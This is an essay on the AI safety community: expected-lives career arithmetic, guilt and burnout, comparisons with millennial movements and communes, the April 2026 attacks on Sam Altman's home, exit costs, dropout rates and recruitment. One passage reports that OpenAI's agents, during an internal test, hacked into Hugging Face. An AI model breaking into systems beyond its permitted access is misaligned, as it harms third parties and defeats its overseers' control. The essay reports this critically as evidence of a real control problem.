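The argument works even without the galaxies. Suppose that a career in AI safety cuts the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people by one in ten million. This is what each of 10,000 people would contribute if together they lowered the chance by a tenth of a percentage point and shared the credit equally. The expected number of lives saved is

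8,000,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 800.

"Expected" means the average over many such gambles. Nearly every career of this kind would change nothing, and about one in ten million would save everyone. Over 80,000 working hours, 800 lives comes to one per 100 hours, or one every two and a half ordinary working weeks.

Few jobs can match that number of expected lives saved per hour, which explains much of the appeal. It becomes a problem when people value their free time the same way. Watching a two-hour film then means saving 0.02 fewer expected lives, and taking a fortnight's holiday means saving 0.8 fewer. An ordinary job ends at an agreed time, and a nurse going off shift hands the patients to another nurse. In this calculation, every extra hour is worth as much as the one before and nobody takes over, so there is no point at which a person may stop working.

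Counting future generations makes this worse. If survival would lead to Bostrom's 10²³ people, the same one-in-ten-million chance is worth 10¹⁶ lives, or 125 billion per working hour, roughly the number of people who have ever lived. At that scale, even a far smaller chance outweighs anything else a person might do with the hour. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism, and many suspect something is wrong with multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous values.

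### Where the arithmetic weakens

The figure of one in ten million is invented. Trials can measure how many deaths a malaria net prevents, but nobody can rerun the century with one researcher fewer to measure that person's effect. The true figure might be a thousand times smaller. It might also be negative, because people who try to make AI safe can make it more dangerous. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* notes that Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which warned about the dangers of AI, helped motivate the founding of OpenAI.

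Returns also diminish, since the first people in a field take the most useful tasks. In one simple model, total progress is proportional to the logarithm of the number of workers, so the contribution of one more worker is inversely proportional to that number. On that model, growth from 400 people to 1,100 cuts a newcomer's contribution by nearly two thirds. A successful applicant also displaces someone. When 2,200 people apply to MATS for about 120 places, the runner-up is probably good too, and the successful applicant adds only the difference between what the two would contribute.

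The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Expected lives saved per career | Working hours per life |
|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 100 |
| The field has 1,100 people instead of 400 | 291 | 275 |
| 60% chance of helping, 40% chance of doing equal harm | 160 | 500 |
| The runner-up would have achieved 90% as much | 80 | 1,000 |
| The chance is one in ten billion | 0.8 | 100,000 |

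If the chance is one in ten billion, a whole career saves less than one expected life, and most well-paid people could save more lives by donating to a malaria charity. Even if the chance stays at its original value, the other three changes together reduce the expected number of lives saved to about six.

Exhaustion can also cancel out the extra hours. Someone who works 70 hours a week for four years and then cannot work for three has put in 14,000 hours, the same as someone who works 40 hours a week for all seven years and is still working.

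All these corrections reduce the loss from taking an evening off, but none eliminates it. Even the point about exhaustion justifies only as much rest as the work requires.

### Guilt and urgency

In *Effective altruism in the garden of ends*, Alterman (2022) describes taking this kind of reasoning to an extreme. He was a cheerful New Yorker who wrote songs for friends and danced until morning. In 2013 he discovered effective altruism and read an article that proposed dead children as a unit of currency, at $800 each, the supposed cost of saving one through charity. He was good at raising money and estimated that he could raise $800 in about the length of a film, so he concluded that watching a film made him a murderer.

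He moved to the Bay Area, worked 12 to 14 hours a day, including weekends, and helped build the movement's main conference. He gave up art, romance, phone calls to his mother and his hope of becoming a father. Two people who worked on AI safety gave him the idea of "Terminator-like focus". He asked the article's writer for a sequel that put a value on time as well as money. The writer declined, saying that "nobody can do 100% effective things all the time without going crazy".

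After a couple of years he began to tire, and decided to allow himself films, poems and dancing to keep himself working. He danced beside a lake in Oakland while wondering how to dance usefully, and it didn't refresh him. He spent most of 2018 to 2021 lying on mattresses, and at times he wanted to die. He was afraid of the usual treatments for depression because they might work, and then he would have to turn himself back into an instrument.

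By his account, he recovered after he looked for the source of his obligation and found none outside himself. He still wanted to help people, and he also wanted music, friends and love for their own sake. He thanks several people, including Anders Sandberg of FHI and Julia Wise, for inspiring him by how they lived.

Alterman's calculations were about global poverty, so this kind of guilt can arise without AI. AI raises the stakes of each hour and adds a deadline. Illness may also have contributed to Alterman's depression. When a reader pointed out that he had also had a gut condition, he answered that the depression began about nine months earlier. He suspects that his experience is common among the most devoted members, and several readers reported something similar, but people who recognise themselves in such an essay are the most likely to comment on it. One 42-year-old reader, however,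 had pledged a tenth of their income and never thought they should give more.

Some readers doubted that Alterman's way out was justified. One thought he had been essentially right in his worst years to believe that his own pleasures count for no more than anyone else's, and that he may indulge them only to keep himself working. Another quoted an argument that careers differ in impact by factors of hundreds, while lives differ much less in how much fun or friendship they contain. Someone who weighs these together will therefore let impact decide nearly everything. That follows if they all belong on one scale, which Alterman had come to deny.

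Urgency can hurt people who feel no guilt. One of his readers had always thought moral obligation was a confused idea, but still began to panic about existential risk under the influence of well-meaning friends. It felt like a plain fact that nobody could be safe until someone had solved AI, and the reader flailed about a lot as a result. The reader later concluded that even a person with one night to prevent a disaster would do better to stay calm.

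### Meaning, grandiosity and pointless work

The same stakes can also motivate people, as they did for Blume when he got out of bed at Benton House for the sake of the universe. Brennan quotes someone familiar with the Zizians, a small group linked to several violent deaths, who described the appeal of their beliefs as "a story in which they matter". The interviewee thought that giving every action great meaning made people feel powerful but also obsess over whether they were bad. If so, people who find this kind of meaning in their work may have trouble avoiding some of the guilt that comes with it.

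Grandiosity begins when a person moves from thinking the cause is important to thinking they themselves are important. According to Brennan, the Zizians and researchers at Leverage Research felt like some of the most important people who had ever lived. Vague projects let them keep this feeling, because anyone with a specific task soon discovers how boring it is. Brennan's interviewee also thought that people who believed this lost their sense of scale, so that an argument over the washing-up and a gunfight with the police could seem about equally serious. This is one outsider's reading of a very unusual group. The feeling isn't justified by the odds either, since someone with a one-in-ten-million chance of making the difference almost certainly won't make it.

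People who cannot get work in the field may feel that nothing else is worth doing. Brennan asks what use it is to be "a nurse or a notary or a novelist" if humanity is about to die out, and describes people who drift from one small grant to the next, or spend their days trying to fix their own minds so that they can finally contribute. The despair is understandable, but the reasoning behind it is poor. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% also believes there is a 90% chance that people will go on needing nurses, and a nurse who relieves a patient's pain this year has helped that patient whatever happens later.

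### Earlier movements that expected the end

People have lived with stakes this large before, usually for religious reasons. The sociologist James Hughes compared such people with technological forecasters in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic. Hughes defined millennialism as the expectation that the present world will be destroyed and replaced by a perfect one. He found it in early Christianity, Buddhist uprisings in China and revolutionary Marxism, and saw signs of it among people who awaited the Singularity.

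Hughes warned of four distortions: too much hope about the outcome, too much gloom, the belief that nothing people do matters, and the belief that their own group has a unique part in saving the world. The last is closest to what Brennan's interviewee described, and the expected-impact argument could easily encourage it. Hughes also thought such movements undervalued ordinary politics. Transformer made much the same complaint about AI safety in 2026, describing a field that had long preferred dense blog posts and closed-door meetings to persuading the public.

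He did not think that fear of catastrophe was always a mistake. Anxiety during the Cuban missile crisis was warranted. In the late 1990s, fear that computers storing years as two digits would fail in 2000 led governments and companies to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. Little went wrong, and many analysts credit the repairs, though people still dispute whether they needed to cost so much. A prevented disaster looks much like a false alarm afterwards, which makes it hard to judge AI safety by its results.

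Among people who expect the world to end, willingness to act seems to depend partly on who they think will cause it. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, describes psychologist Matthew Billet's survey of 1,409 US adults, nearly a third of whom expected the world to end in their lifetime. Those who thought the end was close rated global risks as more severe and were more supportive of extreme measures against them, such as martial law or spending a huge part of the national budget. Those who expected God to bring about the end were less supportive of such measures.

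The AI safety community believed in a near, man-made and preventable disaster, so these results suggest that its members would want drastic action. But the survey was observational, so it can't show that the beliefs caused the attitudes. Dread of a man-made disaster can also discourage people. In UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, Billet says that fear of a climate apocalypse reduces young people's motivation to tackle climate change.

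### When the predicted date passes

The most famous study of failed prophecy suggests that believers who stake everything on a prediction become more fervent when it fails. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, said aliens had warned her of a great flood on 21 December and would rescue her followers by flying saucer. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter and their paid observers joined the group under false pretences. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), the psychologists reported that no saucer came, that Martin received a message saying the group's goodness had averted the flood, and that members who had avoided publicity now sought converts. Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with the evidence.

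In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) checked the book against Festinger's newly unsealed papers and the UFO magazines of the time. The group had been recruiting for months before the flood was due. Martin's follower Charles Laughead had written to dozens of editors, at least one magazine had printed his letters, and the researchers' notes describe members working hard to convert visiting teenagers. The group dissolved soon after the prophecy failed. In 1955 Martin told a magazine editor that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up, and the 24 volumes of her later teachings neither defend the prophecy nor explain its failure.

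The observers also helped produce what they observed. Members revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". On the night itself, he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation, walked out and asked Laughead for help with his doubts. Laughead replied that he had given up too much to stop believing, a speech that became key evidence for the theory. Riecken then went back inside and announced that his doubts had gone. Martin wrote the message about the averted flood only after that.

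Other research mostly supports this. Kelly cites a study of a Baha'i group that lost members and enthusiasm after a failed prediction, and two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses in which recruiting suffered. He also argues that scholars overestimate how often groups survive such failures, because groups that collapse leave little to study.

Kelly's case against the book is strong, but it doesn't disprove cognitive dissonance. In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the historian Aaron Gulyas objects that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs in general even as the prophecy lapsed. Kelly would reply that only belief in the prophecy counts. Both can be right, since people often give up a predicted date but keep the worldview behind it.

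Members of the AI safety community had taken an interest in the original study. Yudkowsky used it in his essay *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* to argue that doubters leave after a failure, leaving a more extreme group. In *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a discussion on LessWrong, one reader suspected that Kelly was exaggerating the gap between the book and the facts, but admitted having read neither the book nor the archive.

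It is doubtful how much of this applies to AI safety. Some forecasters did name dates. Hughes notes that the mathematician Vernor Vinge predicted self-willed machine intelligence by 2023, possibly with apocalyptic results. But most of the community spread its forecasts over decades, so there was no single day when everyone saw the prediction fail. Members therefore avoided the shock Martin's followers had, but they also lacked a clear test of their forecasts. AI has since advanced so fast that members have had little disappointment about its abilities to explain away. The prediction of extinction is harder to check because no one could confirm it afterwards.

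### Manufactured urgency or a real emergency

Some critics think the community generates its own sense of emergency. The podcast episode *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* features the researcher whose team had earlier studied the community's jargon and close networks. Its summary describes AI safety as "propped up by its own spiral of reproduced urgency", much of it rooted in American fear that China will build advanced AI first. Such a spiral could form if people who find the argument alarming take jobs in the field, their forecasts alarm other people, and donors respond to the growing alarm by funding more forecasts.

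Urgency is appropriate if the danger is real. Epidemiologists who fear a pandemic also alarm and recruit one another, and sometimes the pandemic comes. Because this kind of spiral can form around a real threat or an imaginary one, finding it doesn't settle whether the threat is real. Events are more useful evidence. *OpenAI Faces First Lawsuit Over Rogue AI Agents That Hacked Hugging Face* (Gil, 2026) reports that during an internal test that summer, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a large repository of AI models and data. A non-profit has sued, alleging that the breach violated California's anti-hacking law. An incident like this shows that controlling AI agents is already a practical problem, but it is much weaker evidence about the chance of extinction or how much time is left. Even a real emergency doesn't require panic, since fire crews fighting real fires still sleep in shifts.

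By September 2026, people inside the leading labs were saying in public much of what the early community had said on mailing lists. *'Runaway Industrialization' Could Make Earth Inhospitable, OpenAI Researcher Warns* (Wright, 2026) describes three warnings within about a week. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over what he called the industry's recklessness. Bilal Chughtai, a safety researcher, left Google DeepMind and wrote that AI "has the potential to kill us all". The third came from a researcher at OpenAI.

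These cases show that some staff at all three companies were gravely concerned and would say so openly, but three people are too few to show what share of their colleagues agreed. Their fears carry some weight as evidence of danger because lab staff see models that outsiders don't. But the labs hired many people from the AI safety community, and some of them were worried before they arrived, so the evidence is weaker than it may seem.

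### The attacks of April 2026

In the early hours of 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It briefly set a gate on fire and hurt nobody. Police arrested a 20-year-old Texas man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026) reports that he pleaded not guilty on 5 May to attempted murder and attempted arson, and that he also faces federal charges. The state charges carry sentences from 19 years to life, according to Univision's *La IA nos llevaría a la extinción*. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that in July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing. No court had by then decided whether he did it or why.

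Prosecutors say he carried a document that discussed humanity's "impending extinction" by AI, threatened Altman, and encouraged others to pursue further named targets. If they are right, fear of extinction was at least part of the motive. His lawyer says he had publicly advocated peaceful measures against AI and was in a mental health crisis, and that the case is at most a property crime. His parents also describe a recent breakdown. The two accounts are compatible, because a person in a crisis can still fear extinction and may act on that fear in a way they otherwise wouldn't.

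The suspect's reported link to any organisation is weak. Transformer reports that he posted 34 messages over about two years on the public chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. Two days after the attack, someone fired a shot at Altman's house. Police arrested two people, who reportedly had no connection with the first suspect, and released them pending investigation. The second incident is therefore not evidence about belief in AI risk.

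One alleged attack can't show whether warnings about extinction make violence more likely. Transformer points out that decades of dire climate warnings have not led to the attacks on oil executives that one might expect. That is reassuring, but the comparison is imperfect because climate change has thousands of contributors and builds up slowly, while warnings about AI often concern a handful of companies and a short deadline. Hughes predicted in 2008 that violence would follow whenever people who expected the end of the world gave particular scientists or firms a special role in it.

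Weighing harms against 8 billion lives is also dangerous, because almost any harm to one person looks small by comparison. One of Brennan's interviewees described the general problem as "something, something dead babies", which "justifies an awful lot". But the uncertainty that weakens the case for overwork weakens the case for violence far more, because an attacker can be sure of the harm and has almost no reason to think an attack would stop other people from building AI.

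At least one safety organisation had already acted on the worry about language. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, a little over two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the labs down. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down. But people in AI safety were quick to condemn the attack on Altman's home, and praise for it came mostly from social media users outside the field. Transformer likens this split to the one after the unrelated killing of a health insurance executive in 2024.

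## How involvement deepens and leaving becomes costly

Fear of a catastrophe may persuade someone to take a job in AI safety, but it doesn't explain as well why they are still there five years later, when the work has become routine and their former classmates at software companies have bought houses. Sociologists have mostly studied this kind of lasting commitment in communes, which need members to keep cooking and digging long after the initial excitement fades. Many communes break up within a few years, but some last for generations.

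### Kanter's six mechanisms

The sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter compared 30 American communes founded between 1780 and 1860 to see what the lasting ones had done differently. She counted a commune as successful if it survived at least 25 years, about one generation. In her view, members are committed when they want to do what the group needs them to do. Her article *Commitment and Social Organization* (1968) and her book *Commitment and Community* (1972) describe six practices that build commitment, which she called commitment mechanisms.

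Sacrifice and investment discourage people from leaving. Members sacrifice when they give up something they value, such as alcohol, sex or comfort, and Kanter thought people value a membership more when they have given up more for it. Members who leave can go back to what they gave up, but they can't recover what they invested, such as years of work or a farm they signed over.

Renunciation and communion bring members closer to each other. Renunciation means giving up relationships that compete with the group, including, in some communes, an exclusive attachment to a husband or wife. Living far from towns and dressing distinctively make this easier. Communion is the warmth that comes from shared work, regular meetings and rituals, and sometimes from a common enemy.

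Mortification and transcendence make members more willing to obey. In mortification, people give up their old private selves, for example by confessing their faults and accepting the group's criticism. Transcendence, which Kanter first called surrender, is the feeling that the group or its leader serves something greater and morally certain, so following the rules seems right and not just prudent.

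The lasting communes used more of all six mechanisms. The differences were clearest for transcendence and communion, and with only 30 communes, the differences in the other four could plausibly be due to chance. Every commune that lasted 25 years was also religious, so Kanter's comparison can't easily separate the effect of the mechanisms from that of faith. *Measuring Success in Intentional Communities* (Rubin, Willis and Ludwig, 2019) lists further objections from other scholars. For instance, Kanter coded a commune as celibate if it had practised celibacy at any point, but a rule adopted in its twentieth year can't explain how it survived the first nineteen. Older communes also had more time to adopt customs, so some of the mechanisms may be a result of survival rather than a cause of it.

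### Why a strict group can be a better one

In *Sacrifice and Stigma* (1992), the economist Laurence Iannaccone tries to explain why churches with odd and burdensome rules often do well. He treats religion as a club good, something members produce together and enjoy more when the others take part keenly, as when everybody sings a hymn. Some people, though, will come for the singing and leave the work to others. A church can't easily measure enthusiasm, but it can deter people who want to spend most of their time outside the church by imposing a rule that makes life there less pleasant. According to Everyday Sociology Blog's *Strict vs. Lax Churches* (2008), he held that strictness makes people choose to "participate fully or not at all".

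Suppose ten people belong to a group, and each has 10 spare hours a week. Every hour a member gives to the group produces 3 points of benefit, such as meals, help and company, which all ten share equally. Five devoted members have little else to do, so an hour elsewhere is worth 1 point to them. The other five are half-hearted and have fuller lives, so an hour elsewhere is worth 4 points to them.

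The devoted members give all their time and the half-hearted give none. The group's 50 hours produce 150 points, or 15 for each member. A half-hearted member also gets 40 points from outside, for a total of 55.

The group then requires everyone to wear a strange uniform at all times, which makes each hour outside worth only a fifth as much. The devoted members lose nothing, because they never spend time outside. A half-hearted member who stays and still gives nothing now gets 15 + 8 = 23 points, but could get 40 by leaving. Even if all ten members gave all their time, each would get only 30. So the half-hearted members leave, and the five who remain share the 150 points.

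| | Devoted member | Half-hearted member |
|---|---|---|
| No uniform | 15 | 55 |
| Uniform, everyone stays | 15 | 23 |
| Uniform, the half-hearted leave | 30 | 40 |

The uniform also makes slacking less tempting. Before, a devoted member who skipped an hour gained 1 point outside the group and lost 0.3 inside it. In the smaller group, the same member gained 0.2 and lost 0.6.

The uniform doubled what each devoted member received, but at the expense of the people who left. The total for all ten people was 350 points both before and after. In Iannaccone's full model, strictness can also bring a net gain, because each person's enjoyment rises with the enthusiasm of the others. Iannaccone assumed no special religious motive, and extended the model to communes, fraternities, political parties and families.

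Iannaccone and other economists later tested this with money. In the experiment, described on Oxford University Press's blog (2013), people could choose which group to join, and could keep their money or put it into a shared fund that multiplied it. In "high sacrifice" groups, each dollar a member kept was worth 55 cents. Free riders tended to avoid those groups, and the lower private return encouraged members to contribute more. The players had no shared faith or history, so demanding sacrifices can apparently work without either, at least in a laboratory.

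### Religious and secular communes

According to the theory of costly signalling, hard demands test whether a group's members are sincere. Anyone can promise to be loyal, but someone who fasts, dresses strangely and hands over their possessions is probably not pretending. Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, tested the theory by comparing how much 83 nineteenth-century American communes required of their members with how long the communes lasted. Religious communes that demanded more survived longer, but demanding more made no difference among secular ones.

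The reason may be that believers don't expect a divine rule to justify itself, whereas members of a secular commune eventually ask what the rule is for. John Shaver, Richard Sosis and two colleagues found something similar in fraternities. According to their abstract, which the journalist Hank Nuwer reproduces, differences in what fraternities demanded did not explain differences in how much members trusted one another. They suggest this is because secular groups lack repeated rituals tied to beliefs about the supernatural. This explanation fits both results, but they proposed it after seeing the data.

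Even the advantage of religious communes looks weaker in recent times. *Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2006) followed 454 modern communes from 1995 to 2000. Of the religious ones, 86% survived, against 78% of the others. The difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for other factors, using the 233 communes for which they could do so. Communes were more likely to survive if they were larger, older or owned their land. Neither a joining fee nor pooled incomes made a significant difference. Five years is a short test, and the researchers could not trace another 96 communes, many of which had probably folded. Still, the importance of owning land suggests that some of the survival Kanter attributed to devotion may have been due to having a secure place to live.

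Survival is also an odd measure of success for a group with a job to do. FHI closed after 19 years and would have failed Kanter's test, though it had helped to create a research field. To avoid relying on survival, Rubin and colleagues asked living communities how satisfied they were. They received 215 usable responses, mostly from one representative per community, and concluded that how a community makes decisions matters most. This conclusion is nearly circular, because they measured success with questions about how well decision-making worked.

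The AI safety community was mostly secular, so this research gives little reason to think that high demands alone held it together. More plausibly, the demands screened out people who were only mildly interested. Before 2015, low pay and the embarrassment of mentioning the Singularity Institute probably had this effect, although nobody designed them to.

### What the early community asked for

The sociologist Lewis Coser used the term "greedy institution" for a group that wants all of a person's time and loyalty. Egger de Campo (2013), in *Contemporary Greedy Institutions*, explains that members devote themselves voluntarily, in return for benefits that only loyal followers receive. Coser's examples included household servants and missionaries, and sociologists have since applied the idea to competitive chess, where players feel like an elite and must keep proving themselves. A greedy institution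 can keep its members without physically confining them, by making other uses of their time seem less worthwhile, much as the uniform did in the example.

The early AI safety community as a whole was not greedy by this definition. Most of its members were readers and donors with ordinary jobs, and nobody monitored how they spent their free time. Some of its houses and small organisations came much closer to meeting the definition. The presence of Kanter's mechanisms varied just as much across the community.

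| Mechanism | Closest practice in the early community | How strong it was |
|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice | Pledging a tenth of income, accepting lower pay | Present, with no penalty for stopping |
| Investment | Years of specialised work and contacts | Strong for staff, weak for readers |
| Renunciation | Moving far from old friends | Weak, and mostly a side effect |
| Communion | Shared houses, meetups, a common vocabulary | Strong in Berkeley, weak for people elsewhere |
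| Mortification | Publicly correcting one another's beliefs | Weak, and absent in Kanter's full sense |
| Transcendence | Belief that the work might decide humanity's future | Strong, but with little obedience to a leader |

A giving pledge is a clear sacrifice, but not much of an investment in Kanter's sense. The money goes to outside charities and buys no stake in the community, and a member who stops giving is immediately better off financially. Giving What We Can's own figures from 2014, cited in Peter Wildeford's *EA Survey 2018*, show that 1.7% of members formally left each year and another 4.7% stopped answering messages. In *More empirical data on value drift* (2020), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, accepts an estimate that 73% of the members who answered the 2018 survey were keeping their pledge, though the true figure could be from 45% to 88%.

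The pledge may indirectly make leaving harder by reducing how much people can save. Someone who earns £40,000 and gives away a tenth has given £20,000 after five years, which could have covered much of a year without work.

Career changes required more commitment. A mathematician who spent six years on alignment learned a good deal that only a handful of employers wanted, and the longer they stayed, the harder it became to return to an academic job. *Taking the Pledge* (1987), a study of Alcoholics Anonymous, describes commitment as a funnel in which demands rise gradually as people put in more. Many careers in AI safety followed this pattern, starting with an essay and progressing through some comments, a meetup and a summer visit to a job. Each step was small compared with what the person had already done. Blume took a leave of absence from his PhD, so he could go back more easily than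 someone who had resigned outright.

No rule required newcomers to drop their old friends, and effective altruists, like Nichiren Shoshu members, had reason to keep them as possible recruits. But people who moved to Berkeley or Oxford for work saw less of the friends they left behind, and most of the people they met afterwards were colleagues or colleagues' housemates. Some also dated each other, as members of the New York group did. These ties meant that a quarrel at work could also affect someone's home life. People in many professions marry colleagues, and none of this shows that anyone was told to date within the group.

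Mortification was the mechanism closest to absent. LessWrong's regulars corrected each other in public, and readers like Blume gave up cherished beliefs, but they were supposed to do so because of an argument, and they could argue back. Members believed strongly in a great purpose, but Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the effective altruists' funders disagreed about a great deal, and a member who fell out with one of them could often work with another.

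### What a person would lose by leaving

An exit cost is what someone would lose by leaving a group, such as income, housing, friends or purpose. In the uniform example, leaving had no exit cost. Suppose instead that a half-hearted member who leaves also loses a home and most of their friends, together worth 20 points a week. Leaving now brings 40 − 20 = 20 points, while staying in uniform brings 23. The member therefore stays, but is 32 points worse off than before the rule. The demand makes this person unhappy but no longer drives them away, so the leaders see no resignation that might make them reconsider.

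The director of a small institute might ask everyone to work weekends until a deadline that keeps moving. One employee has a year's savings, old friends across the city and a standing offer from a software company. She can say no, because the worst likely outcome is an awkward month. Another employee rents a room from one colleague and is dating another, spent his savings on the move, and needs the job to keep his visa. If he refuses and it goes badly, he could lose his income, his home and his relationship at about the same time. The director doesn't have to threaten him and may not realize that refusing is riskier for him than for her. He may not be sure whether he agrees out of conviction or fear.

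Leaving is hard because people can lose several things at once. Most people who lose a job can rely on a partner's income or a friend's sofa. If the partner and the friend belong to the same small circle as the employer, a single dispute can threaten the job and both relationships. Fellows at Benton House received no stipend, so one who left needed a new home and had not been able to save for it. Leverage Research, a small organisation on the community's edge, provided its workers with housing and therapy.

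Programmers could usually earn more by leaving, and many Bay Area employers wanted to hire them, so pay gave them little reason to stay. A philosopher on a three-year contract at FHI had fewer options, as did anyone who had left university early to work on AI.

Dependence on a few funders made it harder for people to leave an employer while staying in the field. Open Philanthropy became a major funder of several organisations, including FHI and MIRI. A researcher who criticised one of these organisations had to wonder whether their next employer's funder would hear about it. Open Philanthropy may never have held such criticism against anyone, but people would still have had reason to be careful.

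Savings and outside friends do little to protect against the loss of purpose. Someone who leaves AI safety from exhaustion may still think that everyone's life is at stake, whereas people who leave a church have often stopped believing in it. The remaining sense of obligation can be strong. Alterman feared recovering from depression because he would then have to go back to being useful. Someone who feels this obligation can refuse an employer's demands and still feel guilty about it.

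### How many people dropped out

No one has published a good count of people who left the AI safety community. The nearest figures are for effective altruism. Todd collected several, and defined a dropout as someone who had stopped both engaging with the community and doing the kind of work it considers especially valuable. Most of the figures rely on acquaintances or colleagues to judge who was still involved.

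| Group | People | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts giving about half their income, or doing something equivalent | 16 | 5 years | 44% no longer did so |
| Contacts giving about a tenth | 22 | 5 years | 64% no longer did so |
| Centre for Effective Altruism's team in 2011 | 17 | 9 years | 18% dropped out |
| Everyone at a 2014 retreat | 69 | 6 years | About 14% dropped out |
| Speakers at that retreat | 24 | 6 years | 4% dropped out |
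| People who took the EA Survey in 2014 | About 1,500 | 4 years | About 40% no longer appeared |
| People whose career changes 80,000 Hours rated most highly | About 27 | About 2 years | None dropped out |

The highest figures come from *Empirical data on value drift* (2018), which followed up its writer's contacts from his first year in the movement. These figures measure reduced giving, which is milder than leaving. Most of those who stopped giving half their income seem to have dropped to about a tenth, and only about two of the 16 left altogether.

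The largest sample has different problems. In the 2018 EA Survey, 885 people said they had joined by 2014, which is about 60% of the number who took the 2014 survey. But people can stop filling in a survey without leaving a movement, and some of the 885 had probably never taken the earlier one. When Wildeford matched email addresses instead, only 15% of the people who gave one in 2015 returned in 2018. He thought this was much too low, because people change their addresses. Giving What We Can's figures suggested that 74% would remain after five years, which he thought was probably too high.

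Todd guessed that about 10% of the most engaged and socially integrated members drop out or become less involved over five years, compared with 40% of pledgers who have little else to do with the movement. He thought the difference was probably mainly due to having friends and colleagues in effective altruism. Only one of the 24 speakers at the retreat had left, which is consistent with this. But the organisers had presumably invited them because they were already committed, and 20 of them now worked at effective altruist organisations. Drop-out would also be low if leaving had become too difficult. Nobody asked the speakers which of these explanations applied to them.

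It is hard to say whether these rates are unusual. *Retention in EA* compares Todd's 20% for the 2,000 most engaged members with 54% for highly involved teenagers at a Southern Baptist megachurch and 15% to 51% for people who signed up for Freedom Summer. Its figure for vegetarians, 14% to 26%, is almost certainly too low. It comes from an estimate that people stay vegetarian for 3.9 to 7.2 years on average, and if they give up at a steady rate, at least half will have done so within five years. The comparison also depends on who counts as engaged. A commenter on *Estimates of highly engaged EA retention* pointed out that a definition the movement often used covered about two thirds of its survey respondents.

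In 2020, Todd warned that effective altruism had not yet been through a major scandal. FTX collapsed two years later. In *Updates on Community Health Survey Results*, Moss, Elsey and Sleegers (2024) report that 39% of respondents surveyed about a year after the collapse had become less engaged. This figure does not measure how many people left, and those who had left completely were unlikely to answer.

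### Burnout

*What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, by someone who saw a fair amount of burnout at a residency programme, cites a recent survey of about 80 people working on AI safety, animal welfare and similar causes. In the survey, 59% reported burnout, 68% had trouble switching off from work, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Respondents chose to take part, and burnt-out people may have been especially keen to answer, so the true rates could be much lower. The survey is also too recent to describe the early community. Still, one would expect people who think that every hour of work might save lives to have trouble switching off.

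Larger surveys give a more positive picture. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Positive effects of EA on mental health* reports that most respondents to the 2022 EA Survey thought their involvement had been neutral or good for their mental health. However, the Centre exists to promote the movement, and people whose involvement had made them ill were more likely to have left before the survey. *2021 EA Mental Health Survey Results* draws on 352 responses, in which depression and anxiety were the most common problems. Its organisers designed it to learn about people who were already struggling, so it doesn't show how common these problems were in the movement.

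These results may all be accurate. Most members gave the movement some money and a few evenings, which is unlikely to exhaust anyone, while a smaller number worked long hours for it and lived with their colleagues. An average over the whole movement would hide what happened to this smaller group.

### Doctors, soldiers and doctoral students

Many respectable careers ask for at least as much. American hospitals can schedule trainee doctors for up to 80 hours a week. Armies take recruits away from their families, cut their hair, put them in uniform and shout at them. These practices cover most of Kanter's list, and a soldier who deserts can also go to prison. Start-ups often give employees shares that they earn over four years, and those who leave early lose the unearned part. Doctoral students accept low pay for years and depend on one supervisor for the reference they need for their next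 job.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that long hours, low pay and a sense of mission are sinister in themselves. It also helps explain why the early AI safety community's demands seemed normal to the people who joined. Many of them came from universities and technology companies, where working all weekend was already common.

The comparison works less well for exit costs. A researcher at MIRI in 2012 who wanted to keep working full time on the dangers of AI had hardly anywhere to apply except FHI. A doctor can take the same licence to another hospital, and probably doesn't rent a room from their boss. A soldier has a contract with an end date, and can complain to people outside the unit. Some start-ups are more like the small AI safety organisations, with a few friends sharing a flat and an office, but a programmer who leaves one can usually find another. Doctoral study is probably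 the closest match, especially for a foreign student whose visa depends on staying enrolled, but most students can still look for a post at dozens of other universities.

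## Organised recruitment through workshops, student groups and career advice

In 2009 Salamon recruited for the Singularity Institute partly by visiting LessWrong readers. By 2022 the AI safety community also had workshops, summer camps, careers advisers, student groups and paid fellowships, and some of its organisations worked almost entirely on recruitment.

People usually justify this spending with the multiplier argument. Someone who persuades an equally talented friend to spend a career on AI safety has nearly doubled the good their own career will do, and persuading a friend takes far less time than a career. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* points out that the argument depends on how easily a recruiter can persuade talented people, and on how good the recruiter's own research would have been. The argument also has a limit, because if everyone in a field recruits, nobody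 does the research. Coefficient Giving is convinced enough to employ 11 people to fund this kind of work, and they gave away more than $150 million in 2025.

### Workshops and summer fellowships

CFAR hoped some of the people it taught to reason better would then work on the world's most important problems. Participants in its workshops practised techniques on their own lives, including goal factoring, in which a person lists everything an activity does for them and looks for other ways to get each thing. According to CFAR's (2017) case studies, Benya Fallenstein used it in 2013 to work out why leaving a PhD to join MIRI felt impossible. She had already done research with MIRI, which had discussed hiring her. She decided she could fix the drawbacks, and became MIRI's first major hire after it turned to technical research.

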